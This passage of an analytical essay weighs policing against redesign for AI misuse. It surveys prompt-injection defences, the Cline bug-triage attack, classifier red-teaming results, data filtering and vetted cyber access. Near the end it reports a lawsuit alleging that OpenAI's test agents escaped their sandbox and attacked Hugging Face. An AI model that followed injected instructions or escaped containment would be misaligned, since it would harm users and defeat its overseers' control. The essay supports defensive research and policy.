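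*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a way to trust some of the quarantined model's output. If the model must choose from a fixed list of *n* answers, an attacker can influence at most log₂ *n* bits. With eight email categories, an attacker gets at most three bits, which is enough to put a message in the wrong category but not to write a new instruction. This wouldn't help with Bob's address, which could be almost anything.

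### Separating instructions inside the model

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model itself. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally the word "send" gets the same numbers whether it comes from Ana or from the stranger's email. ASIDE takes the numbers for data in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

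A pair of numbers that is (3, 1) in an instruction becomes (−1, 3) in data. The surrounding software selects which text to rotate, so an attacker can't change the label by rewording the text. The developer then trains the model further to use the difference.

Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with ordinary models that had markers around the data. With ASIDE, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect prompt injection and from 15.3% to 8.8% on another. On two harder tests, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The models had no special training against attacks, so developers might get better results by combining ASIDE with such training.

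ASIDE comes closest to the separation that Schneier hoped for, but in these tests it worked like hardening. The rotation marks the email as data, but the model can still follow instructions in it, whereas the redesigned telephone network ignored callers' tones. The models tested were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much ASIDE would help a leading model that already resists most simple attacks.

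### Can anyone solve it?

On the blog of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to distrust products that claim to "stop" them, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

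In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) also think prompt injection cannot be fixed in current models. They recommend assuming that an attacker will get in and restricting what happens next. Ye sees "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable.

Anthropic is much more confident. Discussing Claude Code's security at a conference in summer 2026, Cat Wu said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called its August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". OpenAI makes a narrower claim for Lockdown Mode, which is meant to stop data theft rather than the injection itself. Willison agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved the problem.

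Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Anthropic's tests suggest that known kinds of attack now rarely work on its newest models, but they don't contradict David C's claim that nothing inside a model guarantees this. CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan. That may be enough for an assistant that sends reminders, but not for one that has to judge whether a CV, an invoice or a news article is honest. For that kind of task, the pessimists are probably right for the foreseeable future.

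### Why developers released agents anyway

Developers released agents before they had a structural fix. Willison named prompt injection in 2022, and CaMeL, which he considered the first credible design that didn't just add more AI, appeared in 2025. Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, and in May Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that connects to a user's email, calendar and documents. AI developers connected their models to people's email after the weakness was public knowledge, whereas AT&T had already built its network around control tones when it found the first blue box.

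They mostly cite usefulness and the lack of a better alternative. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that Lockdown Mode reduces functionality, a tradeoff that is worthwhile for people at elevated risk but not for everyone. Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve each action, and its test supports this. It also says that almost all its staff use auto mode. But users have other options. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running programming agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. Google says that each Spark task runs in an isolated environment and that the agent never sees the user's passwords.

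These arguments explain the companies' security settings better than their decision to release agents, which was probably partly a response to demand. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that anyone could install, collected more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within about two months. If the large developers had waited, many people would have used agents anyway, perhaps with weaker protection.

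Rehberger offers a less flattering explanation, the "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term to describe how organisations break their own safety rules, get away with it and come to treat the risk as normal. People often apply it to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Rehberger thinks AI companies are making the same mistake by treating the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

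At least one attack had succeeded by 2026. Cline, which makes a programming agent, used an AI model to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan warned the company that a malicious report could eventually give an attacker the keys needed to publish new versions of its software. Cline was slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers and apparently did nothing worse.

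## Can dangerous uses be designed out of an AI model?

Callers had no legitimate use for control tones, but most of the dangerous things an AI model can do also have legitimate uses. A doctor treating an overdose may ask the same question as a poisoner, and a chemistry teacher has to know which substances are dangerous to mix. Such knowledge is called "dual use", and it is the main reason AI developers can't simply copy what Bell did.

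In software security, legitimate and dangerous uses overlap almost completely. To repair a flaw in a program, someone first has to find it, and usually has to check that an attacker could exploit it. An attacker does the same work but skips the repair. The two uses differ in who owns the software and what happens after the flaw is found, and an AI developer often can't tell either from the request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use". The company therefore blocks most cyber work on its generally available models, and is still trying to keep those blocks from interfering with ordinary secure programming.

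### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology. They measured the effect with exam questions that are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these words to matter and went straight into the training data.
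2. A small classifier read the rest. It removed documents on the unwanted topics and let ordinary biology through.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, more than 8% of the total.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted topics and did as well as the others on tests of unrelated abilities. Those tests might not show what a medical student would lose, though, because the filters were deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little. The models were also small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the four-choice biology questions right, so it is harder to say what filtering would do to a leading model.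 *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering took more away from larger models, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or that a user supplies. That is a serious gap for an agent with a web browser.

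Filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Breaking into computers is a narrow use of general programming skill, so a developer who filtered out everything that helps an attacker would probably end up with a model that programs badly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which describes a way to filter individual words instead of whole documents, acknowledges that dual-use information is hard to filter well but still considers filtering the safer option, because the safeguards developers add after training are so weak.

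Another objection is political. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a censor can use the same technique to remove a historical event or a viewpoint. If the censor filters a public dataset, other developers who train on it will unknowingly pass on the gap.

### Taking knowledge out afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model would be useful. One candidate is "circuit breaking", a short round of further training that aims to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on a dangerous topic, while leaving its processing of harmless text unchanged.

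O'Brien and colleagues found filtering competitive with the best of these methods in ordinary use. But they quote an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, so "removal" is often too strong a word. One advantage of circuit breaking over filtering is that it offers some protection when the dangerous information comes from a document the model is reading, so the two methods work better together.

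Developers can also confine dangerous knowledge during training to a small group of parameters that they can later delete. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* explains that this can produce two models, one without the knowledge for everybody and one with it for trusted users.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping dangerous knowledge in a single model but training it to give dangerous answers only after a special marker. The developer's own software writes the marker, and the model refuses a user who types it into a prompt. This resembles out-of-band signaling, in which control signals travel separately from user content. Anyone who got around the marker could still access all the knowledge, and the paper recommends the method only as one layer of protection among several.

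### Checking who is asking

In 2026, the largest developers mostly left cybersecurity abilities in their models and restricted who could use them. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the programme's expansion to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, who could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI's principle, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), is that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even verified users from creating malware, stealing data or testing other people's systems without permission.

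Anthropic reorganised its own programmes into three tiers in October. It tested two of them, and the ordinary public service, on tasks that simulate attacks with several stages. These are the results in Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*:

| Level of access | Who can have it | Attack tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | All, at the first prompt |
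| Defense | Vetted defenders, including hospitals, small security firms and researchers with a record of finding flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Vetted organisations that test systems with the owner's permission | 0 of 50 |

The third tier, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

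With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on choosing its customers well and monitoring them. Enrolled organisations had to let Anthropic keep their data so that it could look for misuse, although it planned to offer an option without storage later in the autumn.

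Verified access should spare many security workers the false alarms that led to warnings and bans. But it also excludes people in a new way, because a talented beginner has no track record to show and individuals can't get Red Team access at all. Stolen API keys remain a risk here too.

### Blocking requests as they arrive

Few customers have a legitimate need for detailed instructions on chemical or biological weapons, so a developer can block such requests without disappointing many people. But these requests are difficult to recognise. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested classifiers designed to detect them on 5,000 ordinary conversations. The classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

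In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) aimed to make the system stronger while using less compute. The earlier classifiers evaluated the request and the response separately, so an attacker could disguise both. The new ones evaluate the response in the context of the request, while the model is still writing the response. To save compute, a lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive check. In the final version, the lightweight check uses the model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway.

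Anthropic paid people to try to make successive versions of a protected model answer eight forbidden questions. It counted a serious failure whenever a single method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
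| Request and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The failure rate halved, but two and five are such small numbers that chance could explain part of the difference. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, no one found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

It also flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. That figure includes any flags that were right, so the rate of wrongful refusals can't be higher. The final version used one-fortieth of the computing power of the first one to judge request and response together, which had itself cost about 50% more than the separate classifiers. If those cost as much as Anthropic measured in 2025, the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model:

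23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

This is impressive hardening, but the model behind the classifier still contains the same knowledge and may reveal it if the classifier fails to recognise a dangerous request. Experts outside the paid programme found general ways past the two-stage version, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The tone detectors patented for the telephone network had the same limit.

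The low rate of wrongful refusals also depends on the subject. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot about nerve agents, but programmers routinely ask about security, so Anthropic's cyber safeguards, which block most such work, inconvenience far more people.

Classifiers have practical advantages over filtering. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, and it can react to dangerous material in a document the user supplies. But a classifier works only if the developer is running the model.

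### When the developer no longer runs the model

The developer of an open-weight model can't police how it is used or apply any hardening that depends on a hosted service, such as classifiers and identity checks. The marker in *Mark, Don't Erase* wouldn't help either, because whoever runs the model controls the software that writes the marker.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer can rely only on the choices it made before release. It could have filtered the training data, tried to remove knowledge from the finished model, or decided not to publish the weights. Keeping knowledge out of the training data generally withstands much more later modification than suppressing it after training, but neither protection is permanent.

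A developer can release some of a model's abilities and restrict others. For instance, if it had confined dangerous biological knowledge to separate parameters, it could publish the model without them and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories as a hosted service. This would preserve most of the benefits of openness, such as letting outside researchers study the model. However, other developers might not do the same, and an abuser would need only one capable model released with the dangerous knowledge intact.

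### Repairing the target

Defenders can strengthen whatever the abuser wants to attack instead of changing the AI model. Once developers fix a software flaw and users install the update, no attacker can exploit that flaw, including one with an open-weight model.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding software flaws, and the company warned in a leaked document that such models could soon exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 large technology companies early access to Mythos so that they could search their own software and important open-source programs for flaws.

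According to Todd, Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them serious. These figures come from a survey of only some of the partners, and fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had fixed.

The public record for open-source software looks much worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 2 November Anthropic's ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the maintainers of the affected programs. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, adds that Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings in two months but only 15 more fixes.

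VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings, which is unfair because that total counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger may be missing some repairs.

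Even with these corrections, finding flaws has become easier than dealing with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Anthropic has since let maintainers ask for unchecked reports, which leaves the checking to people who are often short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision.

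Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". So far, the delay doesn't seem to have caused a disaster. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws, although it can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, whereas a patch closes one and an attacker can look for another, so a proof is much closer to a redesign. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to produce them for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse).

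Anthropic started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a library a huge variety of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Such a test can only show that the library did not crash on the inputs tried. Claude proved that the tested code would not crash on any input up to a set size, and a separate program checked the proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed.

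Within the limits of such a proof, an attacker's skill makes no difference, as with a parameterised query. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one type of processor and operating system. A library can also do the wrong thing without crashing, for example by accepting a forged password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a proof establishes only what someone chose to state. Now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, they think the hard part is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the point is correct.

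Software is also unusually easy to repair because developers can send out an update. No comparable update can make lonely people immune to romance scams or protect the human body from a new pathogen.

### Permanent policing, or a reason not to release?

If a model needs a skill to be useful, and attackers want the same skill, somebody may always have to watch how people use it. On this view, policing dual-use abilities is a permanent task because no redesign can replace it. Pharmacies similarly keep records of who collects strong painkillers, because drugs that relieve pain can also be abused. The access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this view fairly well, since both companies keep rules in force even for their most trusted customers.

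The objection is that this reasoning gives developers an excuse to release a model they could withhold. If a developer expects its safeguards to fail against serious attackers, it could decide not to release the model, and a promise to monitor it makes release look more responsible than it is. Anthropic showed that withholding a model is possible when it held back Mythos. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports that in May the company was still keeping models of that class from general release because its safeguards weren't ready.

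Holding back also has drawbacks, because it deprives defenders of the best tools and may only delay the danger until another developer releases something similar. But a delay is useful if people can make repairs in that time. They can in cybersecurity, which makes early access for defenders a reasonable compromise, though open-source fixes are slow enough that a few months may not help much. The case for leaving knowledge out, or not releasing the model, is stronger for biological weapons, because fewer customers need the knowledge and defences take longer to build.

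The argument for permanent policing also depends on someone being able to do it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer police how people use it, so the developer can't cite monitoring as a reason the release is safe.

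## When is policing sound, and when does it postpone a needed fix?

Delaying a redesign can be sensible even if the redesign is certain to work, because the money can earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If abuse is rare, that return may exceed the losses from abuse. Road planners face a similar choice when they decide whether to improve a road now or wait for traffic to grow, and their test for delay also applies to AI abuse.

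### What a year's delay costs

The rule in Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger's *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection* (2011) is to postpone a project for a year if the return on its capital cost exceeds the benefits lost by waiting. Postponing a redesign means paying for another year of policing and suffering losses that the redesign would have prevented. Delay therefore pays only if

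iC > M + D

where C is the cost of the redesign, i is the yearly return the money could earn elsewhere, M is the year's policing cost and D is the year's preventable losses.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is $1,000 million, i is 10% and M is $10 million. A year's delay then saves $100 million. If D is $27 million, which is what AT&T lost to all kinds of toll fraud in a year, waiting costs $37 million and leaves the operator $63 million better off. If D is $800 million, the highest estimate for cloned mobile phones, waiting costs $810 million and leaves the operator $710 million worse off.

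Australia's official guidance on transport projects, ATAP, expresses much the same test as a percentage. Planners divide a project's first-year benefits by its cost, and the best time to have the project ready is the first year in which the result exceeds the discount rate. Here the results are roughly 3.7% and 81%, and the discount rate is 10%.

D includes only losses that the redesign would have prevented. Most of AT&T's $27 million came from kinds of fraud that a separate signaling path would not have stopped. Likewise, if half the phone cloners would have switched to some other fraud, D would be $400 million rather than $800 million.

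The cost of the redesign may also change. Jenkins and colleagues add any expected rise to the cost of waiting. If the cost of the redesign were going to rise by $80 million within the year, waiting would cost $117 million even with the smaller losses, so the operator should redesign now. An expected fall makes waiting cheaper, which is part of the case for Bell's decision to wait for electronic switches.

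Some redesigns also leave users with a system that does less than the old one. If users lose U a year this way, delaying the redesign is better when iC + U exceeds M + D. This loss matters more for AI agents than it did for telephones, because separate signaling made calls connect faster.

### Starting before the losses are large

A redesign takes time to build, so an operator that waits until losses justify it before starting will finish too late. Suppose M + D is now $50 million a year and doubles every year. In one year it will reach $100 million, the point at which delay no longer saves money. If the redesign takes three years, work should have begun two years ago.

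The table shows the cost of being late, using the yearly rate at the start of each year and leaving out discounting.

| Work begins | Redesign ready | Policing and losses while late | Return saved | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | In one year | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Now | In three years | $300 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| In one year | In four years | $700 million | $300 million | $400 million |

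The operator in the last row follows the test exactly but doesn't allow for the time a redesign takes to build. But abuse that has doubled for two years may not double again, and an operator that starts building early because of a bad forecast wastes money. It can limit that risk by first paying for design work and a trial, which usually cost much less than changing the whole system.

### Where the test fails

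The test suits losses like toll fraud, which are frequent, fairly similar and possible to repay. It is much less useful for catastrophes. Suppose some form of abuse has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but there is about a 90% chance of no loss in ten years. An operator that estimated D from its own records would probably put it at zero. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) warns that waiting to see how often AI systems fail is especially worrying if the failures could be irreversible or catastrophic. Even with accurate odds, the test is less useful for abuse that could kill people, because money can't reverse a death.

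Defenders have good reason to learn from attacks they can survive. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, compared two defenders with the same budget. One knew every weakness in advance but had to choose a fixed defence. The other knew only about past attacks, and gradually moved money towards the routes attackers had used. Over enough rounds, the second defender did almost as well at keeping attacks unprofitable. This result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget freely. The model also assumes that spending can make an attack more expensive but can't rule it out. It therefore supports flexible policing and hardening over a fixed plan, but can't show that either is better than a redesign that makes an attack impossible.

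The test also assumes that the redesign will work. If it had only a 10% chance of working, the expected saving in the $800 million example would be $81 million, and delay would be the better choice. Böhme and Moore (2010) show why uncertainty can make waiting rational. In their model, a defender faces 25 possible attacks without knowing which will be cheapest for the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to buy all its protection at the start did best by blocking 12 of them, for a return of 31.2% on its spending. A defender who could add protection later blocked only nine at first and earned 52.8%, although it suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. With high uncertainty, the defender who had to buy everything at the start protected nothing. Böhme and Moore caution that the model counts only the defender's own costs, so a strategy that is rational for a company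 may still be bad for the public.

A redesign can also move the abuse or create a new weakness. When British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell. But criminals used cloned cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and losses from purchases made without the physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. The telephone network's separate signaling path ended blue boxes but relied on trust between operators, which others later abused. These examples don't mean the redesigns were mistakes, but they do mean that estimates of D should be lower than the losses from the old abuse.

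### When somebody else pays

Suppose the operator bears only a tenth of the $800 million in losses. Waiting then saves it $100 million and costs it $90 million ($10 million for policing and $80 million in losses). It delays the redesign and gains $10 million, while society as a whole loses $710 million. This happens even though nobody is careless or miscalculates. With these figures, the redesign is in the operator's own interest only if it bears more than 11.25% of the losses.

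Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are particularly likely to fail when the person guarding them doesn't suffer from the failure. Their best-known example is bank card fraud. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal, unless they could show the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist their system was secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless.

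The telephone cases fit this pattern fairly well. Mobile carriers usually absorbed the cost of cloned calls, and they adopted several technical defences within a few years. AT&T had less reason to hurry because, as Gum and Oxford acknowledged, the cost of toll fraud was passed on to customers.

Tyler Moore, who co-wrote both the bank card example and the model of uncertain attacks, later applied the argument to cybercrime in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* (Moore). He had paid a fraudulent $789.99 request on PayPal, and the company closed his dispute within 20 minutes because he had authorised the payment himself. Neither PayPal nor his bank refunded him. He then sorted losses reported to the FBI by whether banks and other intermediaries are usually liable:

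| Year | Intermediaries usually liable | Intermediaries usually not liable |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $915 million | $6,666 million |
| 2022 | $895 million | $9,913 million |
| 2023 | $628 million | $11,489 million |

The gap is enormous, but liability probably doesn't explain all of it. The crimes differ, since an investment scam can take someone's life savings, while a stolen card has a credit limit. Customers whose banks have refunded them may also have no loss to report. Investment fraud accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase in the right-hand column, so growth in that one crime could explain much of the trend. The British and American banks are a better comparison because, as Moore notes, their technology was quite similar.

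Moore wants liability to fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, even if someone else is more to blame. He makes an exception for companies that can't tell what is happening, such as a money-transfer service that doesn't know what a payment is for. How much an AI developer can tell also varies. It may have a scammer's instructions in its logs, but it doesn't know what people do with a model they have downloaded.

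### Making developers pay

AI agents complicate liability because many companies contribute to what an agent does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties could each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the component that caused the error is not. It concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who should be liable for each part of such a system.

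American states are testing existing laws. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land (2026) reports that its claims include negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, and that it wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A developer can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care, and a large policing programme might help it do so. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, which gives it a stronger reason to compare policing with a redesign.

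On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case concerns the conduct of OpenAI's own agents during testing, not people abusing its products. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* criticises both the design of the testing environment and the monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, missed earlier signs that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves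 from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

OpenAI disputes that it should be singled out. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Xinhua adds that OpenAI promised more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access, and more monitoring, so its response combines redesign with monitoring.

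The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to the complaint, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a decision about a billion-dollar redesign. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change its testing practices might matter more than either, because OpenAI could no longer put off the changes to save money.

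The suit can't resolve whether a developer should pay when a customer uses its model to run a scam. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is closer to that question, because the killer was a ChatGPT user. But it faults OpenAI for not notifying the authorities, so a win for the province would mainly encourage more monitoring and reporting.

Liability can also backfire. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies and their insurers may hire lawyers instead of safety engineers, and hide what they learn from an incident so that it can't be used as evidence of negligence. That would be a serious loss because developers' own reports are the main public source on AI abuse. Mandatory disclosure would help, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI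 to report the Hugging Face attack.

A developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe it causes. A company worth $10 billion that causes $50 billion in harm can pay for at most a fifth of it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore recommends rules like those for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophic losses even without negligence, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have their own reason to monitor developers and push for safer designs.

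### How to recognise a harmful delay

Policing is sound when the operator can identify abusers and keep them out, because that keeps losses low at a modest cost. It is also reasonable when the losses are small and someone can reimburse them, or when a redesign would be very expensive because it has to reach every part of a large system. If nobody knows how to redesign the system, policing doesn't postpone a fix, though someone should probably be looking for one. These conditions don't all have to hold. AT&T often couldn't identify its blue box users, but its known losses were small enough to make policing defensible while it waited for better switches.

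Several signs suggest that policing has become a way of putting off a fix:

- The same weakness keeps producing new abuse, whatever happens to the previous abusers.
- The victims bear most of the losses, so the operator can do well out of a delay that harms everyone else.
- The operator measures success in bans or arrests and publishes no estimate of the remaining harm. Outsiders then can't tell whether D is closer to $27 million or $800 million.
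- The operator has no date for a fix. By the late 1970s, Bell had a yearly limit on conversions and a target for 1985, so people could check whether it was falling behind.

Scams run through hosted models show the first three signs, but policing them still looks sound because nobody knows how to redesign the model to prevent them. The payment system may be a better place for a structural fix. Moore points out that banks have transaction data that can reveal suspicious patterns, whereas most victims have never seen the scam before.

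Stolen API keys are more worrying, because thieves keep exploiting the same weakness at the customers' expense. Anthropic is right that its customers lost the keys, but British banks also blamed their customers, and that did not make their cash machines any safer. A developer that had to refund all stolen use would probably have a stronger reason to make its keys harder to copy.

Copying is the opposite case because the developer is the main victim. OpenAI discovered a large campaign to extract its models' reasoning in July 2026 and had changed its API by November. Incentives alone don't explain the speed, since the change was narrow and probably much easier than fixing prompt injection. But a quick fix is what we would expect under the test from a company that bears its own losses.

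Prompt injection shows the clearest signs that policing is postponing a needed fix, at least for agents with access to email, payments or private files. Bans rarely reach the attacker, the attacks all exploit the same weakness, and users bear much of the harm. A complete fix may not exist, but partial ones like CaMeL do, and their main drawback is that they make agents less useful. Suppose an agent is worth $100 million a year to its users and a safer design would remove a fifth of that value. Leaving aside the cost of building it, the safer design is worthwhile if it saves more than $20 million a year in losses and policing. A safer design might quickly become worthwhile for an agent that can make payments, but it may never be worthwhile for one that only summarises public web pages.

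The test is unsuitable for help with biological weapons, because one failure could be catastrophic and banning the user would not undo the harm. Cybersecurity is less clear-cut. Vetted access with monitoring is reasonable there if repairs keep pace, but in open-source software they haven't. The test also doesn't apply to open-weight models, because policing isn't an option for their developers.

### Does policing pay for the fix?

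Developers can reply that policing supports redesign. It lets them keep a product on sale, the revenue pays for research, and they learn what to redesign from the abuse they find. A company that withdrew every product with an unsolved weakness would have less money and know less about how attackers behave.

The second half of this argument has some support. OpenAI describes a "rapid response loop" for the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. An automated attacker searches for new prompt injections, and the company uses the successful ones to train a more resistant agent. One discovery led to a security update before OpenAI had seen the attack in the wild. According to The Decoder, each new class of attack gives the team a concrete target. This is internal testing rather than policing users, but real attacks can feed the same process.

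Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated discovery and repair will eventually cover a fixed, finite set of attacks if every remaining attack has some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each week's testing has a 1% chance of finding any given one. By their formula, 1,152 weeks of testing, or about 22 years, would guarantee a 99% chance of having fixed them all. If the weekly chance were 10%, 116 weeks would be enough.

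But the set of attacks on an AI agent keeps growing as conversations get longer and new tools are added. Majumdar and Chavan show that in this case, each attack can eventually be repaired, but at any given time some attack is still open. OpenAI likewise wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025).

The claim about funding is harder to check, because a company can spend the money it saves by delaying a redesign on new features instead. Anderson and Moore observe that customers usually reward software companies for adding features and being first to market, which makes it rational to ship early and fix security later. A developer could make its claim more convincing by publishing what it spends on structural fixes, which abuse prompted each one, and when it expects to finish the next one.
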